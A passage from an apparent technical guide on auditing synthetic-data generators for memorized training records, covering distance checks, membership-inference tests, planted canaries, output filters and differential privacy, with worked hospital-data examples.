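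Some vendors also delete generated rows that are too close to a training record. Ganev and De Cristofaro tested this on 100,000 sets of points in a plane, sampled from the true distribution rather than from a trained model. The filter left visible holes around the outliers, which revealed where those records were. The effect is much weaker in tables with many columns, unless the attacker is looking for a specific record.

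### What distance checks can still do

Distance checks reliably catch wholesale copying. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, which first appeared in December 2025, tested this by adding between none and all of the real training records to a table of other real records. The DCR score rose in proportion to the leak and reached its maximum of 1.0 on all three datasets. An attack that compares the density of the synthetic data with that of other real data did far worse, scoring only 0.03 on the Texas hospital data when the release contained every training record.

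DCR also agreed closely with the attack-based measures when the researchers overfitted the generators, and its results varied less. It took 7 to 135 seconds per dataset, while the slowest attack took 7 to 90 minutes, though two attacks were faster than DCR. The paper concludes that, because the methods largely agree, statistical indicators such as DCR are preferable for their robustness and speed.

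This evidence has little bearing on cases where a model copies only a few outliers. The smallest leak in the experiment was 20% of the training records, or 200 times the share copied in the ten-patient example. The researchers considered only attackers who see the synthetic table and have no access to the generator. Some of these attacks rely on the same distances as DCR, so it is not surprising that the attacks and DCR agree. DCR could still detect overfitting after the researchers removed up to 10% of the records as outliers, which suggests that it responds mainly to ordinary records. The researchers acknowledge that statistical indicators typically do not address uniqueness.

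Several of the researchers work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data. A later study from the same company is less favourable to DCR. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, compared DCR with membership inference on three tables and eleven generators, counting a risk as detected if the score was above chance in every run. DCR detected a risk in 3 of 33 cases. An attack on the most unusual record detected one in 19 of the 21 cases where the researchers could afford to run it, while the same attack on a typical record did so in 9. For some of the generators trained on Adult, the results were:

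| Generator | DCR score (alarm above 50%) | AUC for the most unusual record | AUC for a typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 12.5% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| ARF (based on random forests) | 19.7% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| PrivBayes (with very weak privacy noise) | 34.0% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| SynthPop (predicts one column after another) | 56.6% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| BayNet | 76.4% | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A low DCR score can hide copying when a model imitates the data poorly. CTGAN's score of 12.5% means that its rows were mostly farther from the training records than held-out records were. If a share c of its rows were copies and the rest still scored 12.5%, the overall score would be about c + 0.125 × (1 − c). About 43% of the rows would have to be copies before the score reached 50%.

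BayNet's score of 76.4% seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose BayNet tables from Adult all passed. Both groups trained the generator on 1,000 records, but Yao and colleagues compared 5th percentiles while Scassola and colleagues used a share. Different settings may also have contributed to the discrepancy. Running both versions of the distance check gives a tester a better chance of noticing a problem than running either alone.

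Scassola and colleagues also mixed real training records into a table of other real records. The DCR score closely followed 0.5 + p/2, where p is the share of copies, so a table with ten copies in 10,000 rows would score 50.05%, as calculated above. The researchers conclude that DCR does not reliably indicate privacy risk. However, DCR took less than 0.2 seconds to calculate, while the strongest attack required training the generator 1,200 times for a single target record.

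Training many extra generators before each release is a problem for organizations that release data often. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that draws synthetic tables from billions of records and refreshes them weekly. The training would delay each release and make the data less valuable, so in practice such organizations use distance-based checks.

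GovTech Singapore's guide *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* also calls the distance checks smoke tests and a first line of defence, to be followed by simulated attacks. It recommends checking whether unusual generated records match real outliers, which addresses part of the dilution problem. It also warns that a high attack score does not always mean a high risk, because the attack may require information that no realistic attacker has.

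Haney and colleagues point out that a low attack score can mislead too, because it may reflect a poor measurement rather than a safe generator. They report successful attacks on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, often where open-source metrics with default settings had rated the generator safe. No single attack method worked best everywhere, so a tester needs to run several.

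Membership inference can't replace a search for near-copies either, because an attack on a few chosen targets would miss a copy of anyone else. The tester still needs distances, but should check each record's distance individually. In the ten-patient example, the ten copies all have a distance of zero, so sorting the 10,000 rows by DCR puts them first.

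## Testing whether one particular record was memorized

Ranking the synthetic rows by distance finds records that the model has already reproduced. If only one patient in the table has a certain disease, for example, a hospital may also want to know whether its model has memorized that patient's record, though no sample has contained it yet. Five kinds of test can help answer this question, and in most of them the tester chooses the records beforehand.

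### Choosing the records

The most isolated records are the natural ones to test, but a tester who measures only the distance to the nearest neighbour can miss them. Suppose the table with one 100-year-old gains a second patient of that age. Each of the two now has a neighbour at distance zero, although everyone else is at least 40 years younger. Their average distance to the five nearest patients is still at least 32 years, against less than 0.1 years for a typical patient. Scassola and colleagues rank records by such an average, using cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two records. The cosine distance between two patients is zero if one patient's values are all double the other's, so the tester should also rank the records by an ordinary distance.

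An average over all columns can miss a record with one odd value. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, therefore picked their outliers by hand, looking for rare categories and numbers beyond a column's 95th percentile. They chose five patients from a table of Texas hospital patients: two with very high bills, one with very high non-covered charges, and two with unusually severe illness and a high risk of death.

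The tester also needs some randomly chosen records, because results for outliers don't predict results for other records well. In Scassola and colleagues' experiments, an attack's success against the most unusual record had a correlation of 0.00 with its success against a typical one. A handful of random records is too few. Yao and colleagues found that 54 records in 1,000 were highly vulnerable in the tables BayNet generated from the Adult dataset. At that rate, a random sample of five records would include no highly vulnerable ones about 76% of the time, and the tester would need about 54 random records for a 95% chance of including at least one.

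The tests differ in cost, in the access they require and in how they usually mislead:

| Test | What the tester does | Generator training runs | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Compares models trained with and without the record | About 100 for all records together | Training data and the model's density | Misses duplicated records |
| Shadow models | Trains a classifier to recognize synthetic tables made with the record | Up to 1,200 per record | Training code and a lot of extra data | Finds only traces that the chosen features capture |
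| Canaries | Plants artificial records and looks for traces of them | 1, plus a few reference models | Control over the training data | Canaries may behave unlike real records |
| Matching against a control group | Counts rare details that reappear, for training and held-out people | 1 | Output, training data and held-out data | Misses details that the tester did not look for |
| Internal inspection | Searches the model itself for the record | None | The model | Largely untested on records that appear once |

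### Retraining with and without the record

Computing the counterfactual score by leaving out each of the 162,770 celebrity faces that van den Burg and Williams used, one at a time and with ten repetitions, would take more than 1.6 million training runs. Their cross-validated version takes 100. They split the data at random into ten equal parts, train ten models that each leave out one part, and repeat the procedure with ten different splits. Every record is then in the training data of 90 models and held out from the other 10. Its score is

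M(x) = log(average p(x) over the 90 models trained on x) − log(average p(x) over the 10 models that held x out)

where p(x) is the density that a model gives the record. The handwritten digit whose log-density rose from about −178 to about −97 has a score of −97 − (−178) = 81.

The score averages the models' densities before taking the logarithm, so a single model with a high density can dominate the result. Suppose nine of the ten held-out models gave the digit a log-density of −178 and the tenth gave it −120. The logarithm of the average density would be −122.3, and the score would drop from 81 to about 25. A high score therefore means that practically none of the models could predict the record without training on it. The first term is computed the same way, so one training run that strongly memorized the record is enough to raise it.

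Van den Burg and Williams called the 5% of faces with the highest scores highly memorized. Faces that the VAE gave a low likelihood were more common in this group, but more than half of the group had likelihoods within the central 90% of all the faces. A developer who inspected only the faces with extreme likelihoods would miss most of the highly memorized ones. Looking at the pictures would not help much either, since some of the most memorized photographs in CIFAR-10 seemed no more unusual than the least memorized ones.

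The density near a record can depend entirely on that record even if a given batch of samples contains nothing close to it, so the score's weak correlation with nearest-neighbour distance does not mean that either measurement is wrong.

High memorization scores can appear early, so stopping training early doesn't remove the need for the test. In the VAE trained on digits at the higher learning rate, the most memorized images already had large scores before a gap opened between training and test loss, and the scores then levelled off.

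The method has three weaknesses. Its score is an average over many training runs, so the one model a developer releases may have memorized more or less than the average. It gives low scores to duplicated records unless the tester puts all the copies in the same part of the split. It also needs a density, which GANs do not provide. For a GAN, the tester can train several models with the record and several without, draw the same number of samples from each, and compare how many fall near the record. Such a comparison exposed the person from Holland-Netherlands in the Adult table.

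### Shadow models

An outsider who has only a synthetic table cannot retrain the developer's model, but can imitate it by training similar models, called shadow models, on other data from the same source. A tester can play this attacker:

1. Draw a training set from the other data, train the generator on it and produce a synthetic table. Label the table "without".
2. Add the target record to the same training set, train again and produce another table. Label it "with".
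3. Repeat both steps with new training sets, and reduce every table to a list of features, such as averages or the frequency of each category.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of table apart, and apply it to the table under test.

Stadler and colleagues did this for five outliers and five random records in each of two tables, Adult and the Texas hospital data. They report a "privacy gain", which is 1 when the synthetic table gives the attacker no advantage and 0 when it is as revealing as the original data. For example, if the classifier labels 90% of the tables made with the record as "with", and 10% of the others, its advantage is 0.8 and the gain is 0.2.

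The random records had a gain close to 1. Four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 with the simplest set of features, for each of three generators. With CTGAN, one of these outliers had a gain below 0.005, so the attacker could practically always tell whether that patient was in the data.

The most exposed record varied with the generator and the features the attacker used. On the Adult dataset, when the attacker used simple summary statistics, every record had a gain of at least 0.64 in tables generated by IndHist. When the attacker used correlations between columns, the minimum fell below 0.32 and a different record was the most exposed. A tester who tries only one set of features may therefore miss a record that is exposed under another.

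IndHist draws every column independently, so a successful attack does not prove that the model copies the record. An extreme value can give a person away by widening the range of a column. Stadler and colleagues found this problem in two generators that were supposed to guarantee differential privacy. They set the privacy parameter ε to 0.1 (smaller values give stronger guarantees), which should have ensured a gain of at least 0.89 for every record, but two of the five Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1. The software read the range of each numeric column and the list of possible categories from the private table, a step the guarantee did not cover. Once the researchers supplied this information separately, most outliers had at least the guaranteed gain.

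The main obstacle is the amount of computation and data required. Besides the 1,200 training runs per target record, Scassola and colleagues' attack needed additional data 20 to 74 times the size of the training set. Testing one record takes 20 hours if the generator trains in a minute and 50 days if it trains in an hour. Using fewer runs makes the result less precise. With 100 test tables of each kind, a classifier that only guesses will have an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests.

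### Cheaper membership tests

Scassola and colleagues' method, ReMIA, requires only two training runs because it replaces the question with an easier one. The tester trains the generator once on each of two groups of real records, then checks whether the two synthetic tables reveal which group each record came from. The groups can share some records to save data. With 10,000 records, for example, each group could contain 3,333 records of its own and 3,333 shared records.

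The tester then trains a neural network to tell the two synthetic tables apart, deliberately overfitting it until its AUC on the synthetic rows reaches 0.99. Next, the network sorts the real records that were in only one of the two training sets by which set they came from. If it does better than chance, the synthetic tables contain traces of individual records. On the researchers' mixtures of training records and other real records, the AUC was close to the best that any membership attack could achieve.

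ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of the 33 combinations of table and generator, far more than the distance check. However, it is a poor test of a particular outlier. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with the success of shadow models against a typical record, but at only 0.17 with their success against the most unusual record. For PrivBayes trained on Adult with very weak privacy noise, ReMIA scored 0.61, while the shadow models scored 0.80 against the most unusual record.

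ReMIA averages over many records, so it can miss the memorization of a single one. If the network identified one outlier perfectly and guessed for the other 999 in its group, the AUC would be 0.5005. Looking at the network's output for that outlier alone would not help much, because a guess is right half the time.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, describe a method called Gen-LRA that needs no training runs at all. It uses only the published table and a reference set of other real records. The tester fits a kernel density estimate to the reference set, adds the target record x and refits. The score is the resulting increase in log-density, summed over the ten synthetic records s closest to the target:

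score(x) = Σ [log p_with x(s) − log p_without x(s)]

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 patients, one aged 97 and the rest spread evenly between 20 and 60. Each curve has a standard deviation of two years. If the target and a synthetic patient are both 40, adding the target raises the log-density at that age by 0.007, since many reference patients are already close to that age. If they are both 95, the increase is 0.97, or 140 times as much. The score is therefore high when synthetic records lie close to the target in a region where real records are scarce.

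Ward and colleagues suggest treating any positive score as a sign of some overfitting. This rule is too strict for an isolated record, because a 95-year-old who was never in the training data would get the same high score if the model happened to generate a patient of that age. A tester should compare the record's score with the scores of equally isolated held-out records.

Ward and colleagues tested Gen-LRA on simulated tables of 500 rows and 40 columns, in which each row had a 50% chance of being a blurred copy of one of 500 training records. When the blur was slight, a simple distance attack and Gen-LRA using only the closest synthetic record both had an AUC of about 0.69 and identified about 40% of the training records with no false positives. This is about the most any attack could identify, because 250 copies drawn at random from 500 records cover only about 39% of them. When the copies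 were more blurred, the distance attack lost most of its power, while Gen-LRA with ten neighbours kept working. With the strongest blur, every attack failed.

The simple distance is therefore enough for near-copies, and Gen-LRA adds most when the copying is looser. Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any competing method in a benchmark of 1,525 synthetic datasets, but the AUCs were modest. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) reports a median AUC of 0.594 for Gen-LRA over the 100 runs with the most leakage. These figures average over up to 1,000 training records per run, so an individual record could still be at much higher risk.

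Ward also shows that testing one table at a time underestimates the risk when a database spreads a person's details over several linked tables, such as patients, admissions and prescriptions. In that case, the test should treat everything the database holds about a person as one record.

### Planted canaries

A canary is an artificial record that a tester plants in the training data to see whether the model reproduces it. The tester creates many canaries, plants a random half of them, and checks whether the planted ones can be told apart from the others. One training run then gives hundreds of results, and because the tester chose the planted half at random, any systematic difference between the halves must come from training.

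In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral 7B, a language model they fine-tuned on film reviews, news articles or sentence pairs. They invented 1,000 canaries for each model, planted about half of them in the training data up to 16 times each, and had the model generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original. One attack measured how probable each canary was under the model compared with four reference models. Another used only the synthetic text, measuring how probable the canary's pairs of adjacent words were in that text.

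On film reviews, with each canary planted 12 times, the attack on the model had an AUC of 0.999 and the attack on the synthetic text had an AUC of 0.62. A canary planted 16 times was about as easy to detect from the text as one planted twice was from the model. When the researchers allowed very few false alarms, it was only as easy to detect as one planted once. A canary therefore has to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be equally easy to detect from the text.

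Meeus and colleagues varied the perplexity of the canaries, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. As perplexity rose, the attack on the model kept improving, but the attack on the generated text improved only at first, then fell to chance for random strings. Similarly, the most isolated images planted in diffusion models left traces inside the model without appearing in its samples. A tester who audits a synthetic table with very unusual canaries may therefore wrongly conclude that the table is safe.

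Meeus and colleagues found that canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending worked better, because the model is likely to write the ordinary beginning and then continue with the memorized ending. On film reviews, tests for 50-word canaries that began with 30 ordinary words had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for entirely artificial canaries. By analogy, a hospital could plant invented patients with common ages and diagnoses but one unusual combination of treatments.

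The attack detected small shifts in the frequency of word pairs and did not require near-copies. Eight-word runs from a canary hardly ever appeared in the synthetic text, and they were about equally rare whether or not the canary had been in the training data.

The number of canaries limits the test's precision. With 500 planted and 500 left out, chance alone can produce an AUC of up to about 0.54, so the 0.534 the researchers measured for some canaries among the sentence pairs is not clear evidence of a leak. With 50 of each, the AUC would have to exceed about 0.62. The method suits large datasets, because planting 500 invented patients in a table of 1,000 real ones would change the data too much for a realistic test. The developer should also train a separate copy of the model on the canaries, because the released model may otherwise reproduce the invented patients.

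### Matching rare details against a control group

A patient's phone number may turn up in synthetic data because the model memorized it or by coincidence. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) estimate how often such coincidences happen by using held-out people as a control group. They toss a coin to assign each person to training or to the control group, then list details that belong to only one person in the whole dataset, such as names, account numbers or runs of 11 to 20 words. The model cannot have learned the held-out people's details in training, so the researchers call any that appear in its output phantom disclosures.

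In one test, researchers fine-tuned a small language model on finance documents full of fictitious personal details and generated 100,000 documents from it. The output contained 763 of the unique details, 492 from people in the training data and 271 from people in the control group. The control matches were coincidental, and since the two groups were about the same size, roughly 271 of the training matches probably were too. That leaves about 221 that training can explain, so a match with a person in the training data had only about a 45% chance of being a real leak.

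The total number of matches is hard to interpret without the control group. Amin and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite documents, with instructions to leave out personal details and avoid repeating sentences. For the finance documents, the output matched 17 details from the rewritten half and 14 from the control half, which is close to what chance would produce. For a set of job postings, it matched 116 details from the rewritten half and 5 from the control half, so about 96% of the 116 were real leaks.

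To decide whether an excess is larger than chance, the researchers calculate a lower limit on the share of matches that come from the training half:

lower limit = T/ℓ − √(½ · ln(1/α) · Σ dᵢ²) / ℓ

Here ℓ is the total number of matches, T is the number from the training half, dᵢ is the number belonging to person i, and α is the accepted false-alarm rate. With an even split, a limit above 0.5 shows that training had an effect. For the finance documents, the limit was 0.59 with α = 0.05.

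The sum of squares is needed because all of one person's details go into the same group. If the matches belonged to 763 different people, the limit would be 0.60. If they belonged to 38 people with about 20 details each, the same counts would give a limit of 0.45 and prove nothing, since the coin tosses for a few people could have produced the imbalance.

The same approach works for tables. The tester lists the values and combinations of values that only one person has, and counts how many reappear for each half. The test needs only one training run and no access to the model, but it covers only the kinds of detail on the list. Amin and colleagues partly fill this gap by using embeddings to compare the meaning of texts. On rewritten newspaper comments, their method identified the original comments with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.51 for the canary method, although the rewriting had changed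 most of the words. This was an easy case for embeddings because every output was a rewrite of one particular comment.

### Searching inside the model

A tester with access to the model can search for a record directly instead of waiting for it to appear in the output. For GANs, Webster and colleagues' method, latent recovery, searches for the latent code whose output is closest to a given record. It starts from a random code and adjusts it step by step, and the remaining distance is the error. To judge a single outlier, the tester should compare its error with the errors of equally isolated held-out records. If the model had not memorized the outlier, its error would be smaller than those of 99 such records only 1% of the time.

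van den Burg and Williams point out that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best code. It can stop at one that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better code exists elsewhere. The tester should start from many random codes, and should treat a failed search as weak evidence that the generator cannot produce the record.

A successful search can also mislead, because the generator may produce the record only from a code that users would never draw. If a code consists of 128 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all codes have a length between 9 and 14. If the search ends at a code of length 30, ordinary sampling will practically never produce the output it found. Restricting the search to codes of typical length avoids this problem.

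For diffusion models, the critical scale gives a comparable test of a single record. Most other detectors for these models examine prompts. At each generation step, a text-to-image model estimates the noise with and without the caption, then amplifies the difference so that the picture follows the caption more closely. This difference tends to be unusually large when the model has memorized the caption's picture. Researchers have built detectors based on the size of this difference, the curvature of the model's probability density, and how the model distributes attention over the caption's words.

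In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the unfinished image changes at each step. They record the average change and its standard deviation for 50 ordinary captions, then calculate how many standard deviations a new caption's change lies from that average. The score is the largest value over all steps. If the average change at a step is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a change of 13 gives a value of 6 at that step.

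On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with eight images per caption, this detector had an AUC of 0.9995 and caught 99.2% of the memorized captions at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector based on the size of the difference caught 98.8%, and the one based on attention caught 69.8%. With one image per caption, Huang and colleagues' detector caught 90.4%.

These figures come from an easy test, in which the memorized captions were 500 prompts for images already known to be duplicated in the training data and the others were 500 ordinary prompts. A model may reproduce an image it has seen a hundred times or more in nearly every attempt, so the signal is strong. The benchmark does not measure how well the detectors recognize an image that appeared only once. The little evidence on such images is less encouraging. In *From Modes to Memories*, training images seen once were hard to distinguish from held-out ones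 unless they were as unusual as the coloured digits.

False alarms would also outnumber true detections if copies of unique images are as rare as the extraction experiments suggest. If one caption in 10,000 led to such a copy, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless captions for every memorized one it could find. A developer who wants to know about one patient's scan can avoid that problem by generating several hundred images from the scan's own caption and comparing them with the scan.

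## What to do when near-copies are found

The search may find a generated row that resembles the record of one of the hospital's patients. Before changing anything, the tester has to determine whether the row is a copy, whether the model learned it from that patient, and what caused the copying.

### Confirm the match and find the cause

For tabular data, the tester compares the two rows column by column and checks how many other people share the matching values. A row that matches one patient on age, postcode and a rare diagnosis is more serious than one that matches on a dozen values that thousands of patients share. For images, two people should judge the match.

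Some matches are coincidences. The match rate for held-out records shows how many to expect, but not which ones they are.

To check whether particular matches depended on patients' records, the tester can remove all the suspected patients at once, including any repeats of their records, retrain the model and draw new rows. A match that reappears did not depend on the patient's record. One new table is not enough for this comparison. If the original model produced a row once in 10,000 draws, the tester needs about 30,000 new draws before the row's absence is good evidence that it depended on the record.

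If the match does depend on the record, the next step is to look for the cause:

| Likely cause | How to check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Count exact and near-exact repeats of the copied record, including any that the developer added to balance the data | Merge the repeats |
| Too little data | Retrain on half the records and see whether copying rises | Collect more records |
| Too much training | Test earlier saved versions of the model | Stop earlier |
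| A rare category or label | See whether the copies share a value that few training records have | Group rare values |

### Why deleting near-copies can expose a record

The quickest fix is to delete every output that lies too close to a real record, without changing the model. But the deletions leave a gap that shows where the record is.

Deleting generated records because they are close to real ones can reveal the real ones. Suppose a model has learned the distribution of hospital bills without copying any patient's record. It generates 1,000 bills spread evenly between $100,000 and $200,000, about one per $100. One real patient in this range has a bill of $150,000, and nothing in the synthetic table points to it. The hospital then deletes every generated bill within $2,000 of a real one, which removes about 40 bills between $148,000 and $152,000. A gap that wide would practically never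 occur by chance, so a reader can conclude that a real patient's bill is there. The middle of the gap lies within $150 of the actual bill about 95% of the time.

The attack gets harder as the number of columns grows, because most of the space is empty even without filtering. Ganev and De Cristofaro divided the space into cells, drew synthetic tables from the true distribution, filtered them and looked for cells that stayed empty. With two columns, they found 108 empty cells, one for each of the 108 outliers. With three columns, they found 140 empty cells for 118 outliers. With four, 26,236 cells were still empty when the 12-hour time limit ran out, too many to pick out the 110 outliers.

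An attacker who has a particular person in mind doesn't need to search the whole space. Ganev and De Cristofaro could expose the hole around one chosen point in under three hours when the data had up to eight columns. When they could request rows with particular values, they could do it in seconds, even with more than 100 columns. The danger is greatest for services that let users generate rows on demand, and small for a single published table with many columns.

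MOSTLY AI, a company that sells software for making synthetic data, advises its customers never to remove synthetic records that exactly match training records, provided that the model generalizes and the developer has protected extreme values. Deleting a coincidental match doesn't improve privacy and may reveal information about the training data. But if the model has memorized a patient's record, publishing the copy exposes the patient's data, and deleting it leaves a model that can produce it again. It is then better to discard the table and fix the model. A hospital that cannot retrain the model and will publish only one table with many columns is probably still safer deleting an exact copy than publishing it.

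### The case for filters

Three of the twelve vendors that Ganev and De Cristofaro examined still use filters to delete outputs too similar to training records, and one of the three also deletes outliers. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* argues that such filters protect strongly against several attacks with minimal loss of accuracy, and catch copies even when a model overfits by accident. It accepts that they are unsuitable when the developer wants a differential privacy guarantee, because a filter uses the training records again after training.

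For medical images, *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency* (2025) proposes three requirements for a filter. It should catch near-copies, which the researchers produce by prompting a diffusion model with the text paired with a training image. It should let through real images of patients who were not in the training data. And it should reach the same decision whatever random seed was used to train it, so that a patient's protection doesn't depend partly on chance.

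The most detailed recent proposal is *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, which combines a filter with a repair step for missing categories. The filter gives every real record a radius equal to the distance to its nearest real neighbour. A generated row is unsafe if it falls inside any record's radius. The filter repeatedly replaces the worst row with a new draw until the share of unsafe rows falls below a limit. The recommended limit is roughly 20% to 35%.

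They tested the filter on tables of credit card clients, heart patients and census records, using a GAN and a VAE. With moderate limits, the mismatch between real and synthetic category frequencies fell by up to 36%, and classifiers trained on the filtered synthetic data performed within about 1% of those trained on the unfiltered data. Under the strictest limit, the synthetic rows were farther from the training records, whose share of the total nearest-neighbour distance rose by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points. But an attacker who knew some of a person's details could guess the others about as well as without the filter. They state that the filter offers no formal guarantee.

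The design has three weaknesses for rare and repeated records. First, the radius isn't compared with a baseline from held-out real records. With one numeric column, a new real record lies between two existing ones and has an even chance of falling within the radius of each, so about 75% of ordinary new records would be classed as unsafe. Limiting unsafe records to 20% therefore pushes the output farther from the training records than new real data would be, which leaves holes around them.

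Second, a record that appears twice has a radius of zero, so the filter never flags a copy of it. Models copy repeated records most often, so the developer would have to merge duplicates before using the filter.

Third, the repair step can restore values that expose people. When the generator has dropped a category, the program retrains the upper layers of a copy of the generator on the rows with that category, adding random rows if there are fewer than ten. It then replaces ten rows of the table with rows from this temporary model. In the Adult census data, the category that the VAE had dropped covered 0.003% of the records, or one or two people. This kind of value exposed the person from Holland-Netherlands in tables that passed the distance checks.

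### Changing the data and the training

Merging repeated records is the easiest remedy and, for images, the one with the strongest evidence, since models copy heavily repeated pictures far more often than single ones. But merging does not protect a record that appears only once. In tables, the developer should merge repeated entries for the same person, not all identical rows. Merging the rows of 50 different men aged 37 into one would remove a real pattern from the data.

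Stopping training earlier works when outputs become good before copying starts. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, training on more images widened the gap between these two points, so collecting more data and stopping early reinforce each other. The drawback is that one stopping point has to serve the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues found that GANs learn the cars, trucks and ships in CIFAR-10 sooner, and memorize them more, than the deer, birds and frogs. Stopping early enough to avoid copying the vehicles may therefore leave the generated animals poor.

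Replacing rare categories before training removes values that could identify someone. MOSTLY AI's *_RARE_ values* describes two ways to do this. The default replaces every rare category with the label "_RARE_", which keeps the frequencies of the other categories but loses detail. In a column of surnames, it can turn almost every value into "_RARE_". The other method substitutes a common category from the same column, so "President of the United States" might become "Senior Account Manager". This avoids the odd label but inflates the frequencies of the common categories.

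Grouping handles one column at a time, so it misses people who are unusual only in their combination of values. The cut-off can also leak a little information. If the software keeps only diagnoses that at least ten patients share, someone who knows of nine such patients and sees the diagnosis in the table can conclude that there is a tenth.

Deleting outliers from the training data has limited benefit, because removing the most vulnerable records makes others vulnerable. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* describes this as a "privacy onion effect". For example, among patients aged 40, 41, 42, 60 and 100, removing the 100-year-old leaves the 60-year-old as the most isolated.

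### Rejecting near-copies during GAN training

In 2022, Bai and colleagues moved the filter from the output into training. Before each generator update, their program uses features from an image classifier to measure the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image. If the distance is below a threshold, the program discards the image and draws another, so the update does not push the generator further toward that record. The discriminator still trains on every generated image. Users sample from the finished model without a filter.

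The researchers trained three GANs on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, repeating each experiment four times. They measured copying with the three-sample test of Meehan and colleagues, where a negative score indicates copying. For BigGAN, raising the threshold to 0.13 brought the score closer to zero with almost no change in FID. Higher thresholds reduced copying further but made the images worse, and the score was still negative at a threshold of 0.16. They suggest starting with a threshold equal to the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour, which was 0.15.

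The improvement was largest for the classes the GAN had memorized most, and it held when the researchers measured distance with other classifiers. Data augmentation, which trains a GAN on altered versions of its images, improved quality but had the worst copying of the three until the researchers added rejection. The main drawback was that training took up to twice as long.

These results concern the average pull towards the training data, so they are weak evidence about single records. A fixed threshold is also the same in every region, so around a record whose nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, the generator can still learn to produce images at a distance of 0.14 that no other training record explains. Since the rule depends on the private records, it provides no privacy guarantee.

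### Why differential privacy limits memorization

Differential privacy is the only remedy here with a mathematical guarantee. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

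Drawing a sample from a trained model doesn't use the training records again, so the differential privacy guarantee also covers the sample. If δ is zero, the average density that the model gives a record is at most e^ε times as high when the record is in the training data as when it is not. Van den Burg and Williams' memorization score is the logarithm of that ratio, so it cannot exceed ε. Their handwritten digit had a score of about 80, while a model trained with ε = 1 could not give any record a score above 1.

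How much this protects the 100-year-old depends on ε. Suppose a model trained without this patient would generate an age near 100 once in a million draws. A model that fully memorized the patient's record would do so once in 1,000 draws.

| ε | Highest score allowed | Most often the model could generate an age near 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 370,000 draws |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 6,700 draws |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 45 draws |

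At ε = 10, the differential privacy limit allows more leakage than complete memorization would cause, so it doesn't rule out any degree of memorization. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, report that real deployments tend to use ε values between 1 and 20. They add that actual leakage is often well below the limit, because reaching it usually takes an unrealistically powerful attacker. Repeated records loosen the limit further, so developers should merge duplicates before training.

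In a GAN, only the discriminator sees real records. DPGAN, a differentially private GAN, limits how much any one record can change the discriminator's weights, then adds random noise to the combined update. The generator learns only from the discriminator, so the privacy guarantee covers it too. The combined effect of a thousand similar patients is larger than the noise, so the GAN can still learn what they have in common, while the noise hides the effect of one unusual patient.

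Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for rare groups. Suppose three of 10,000 patients have a certain disease, and a model trained without them would generate it once in a million rows. With ε = 1, including all three in training can raise that rate by a factor of at most e³, or about 20. The model would then generate the disease at most about 20 times in a million rows, one-fifteenth of the true rate of 300 in a million. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite the US Census, where differential privacy distorted the counts of small and minority communities and raised concerns about unfair funding.

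Training is also slower, and even well-checked software has contained bugs that silently weakened the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer then filters the output against the real records or publishes exact distance scores.

### What to report

A statement that "no near-copies were found" means little without details of the search. The pass/fail tests also give inconsistent results. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 tables from a known distribution, without using a model that could have memorized anyone's record, and only 274 passed all three of the usual tests. When they kept one synthetic table and split the real data differently 1,000 times, it passed 380 times. A developer who redraws until a table passes would need about four attempts on average, so a report should state how many tables and splits the tester tried.

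*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) describes its test clearly. The training data combined 5,000 artificial patient records with 100 planted canaries, each containing an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". Twenty canaries appeared once each, and further groups of 20 appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times each, for a total of 7,340 training records. These details show that the test covers short secrets at known levels of repetition and involves no real patients.

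For the hospital, a report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out patients, split by patient before training |
| Distance | Sum of differences over all columns, with bills scaled by range and again by percentile |
| Baseline | 512 generated rows closer than the held-out 5th percentile, against 500 ± 31 expected |
| Draws | One table of 10,000 rows, with no near-copies, which puts the copying rate below about 1 in 3,300 |
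| Records tested individually | The 50 most isolated patients and 100 random ones, each against similar held-out patients |
| Attempts | Two earlier tables discarded, with reasons |
| Not tested | Combinations of three or more columns, attackers who can query the model, and any later table |

The last row matters most to anyone who reuses the data. The report should also describe how the tester chose the isolated patients, without identifying them.

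### Claims of anonymity under data-protection law

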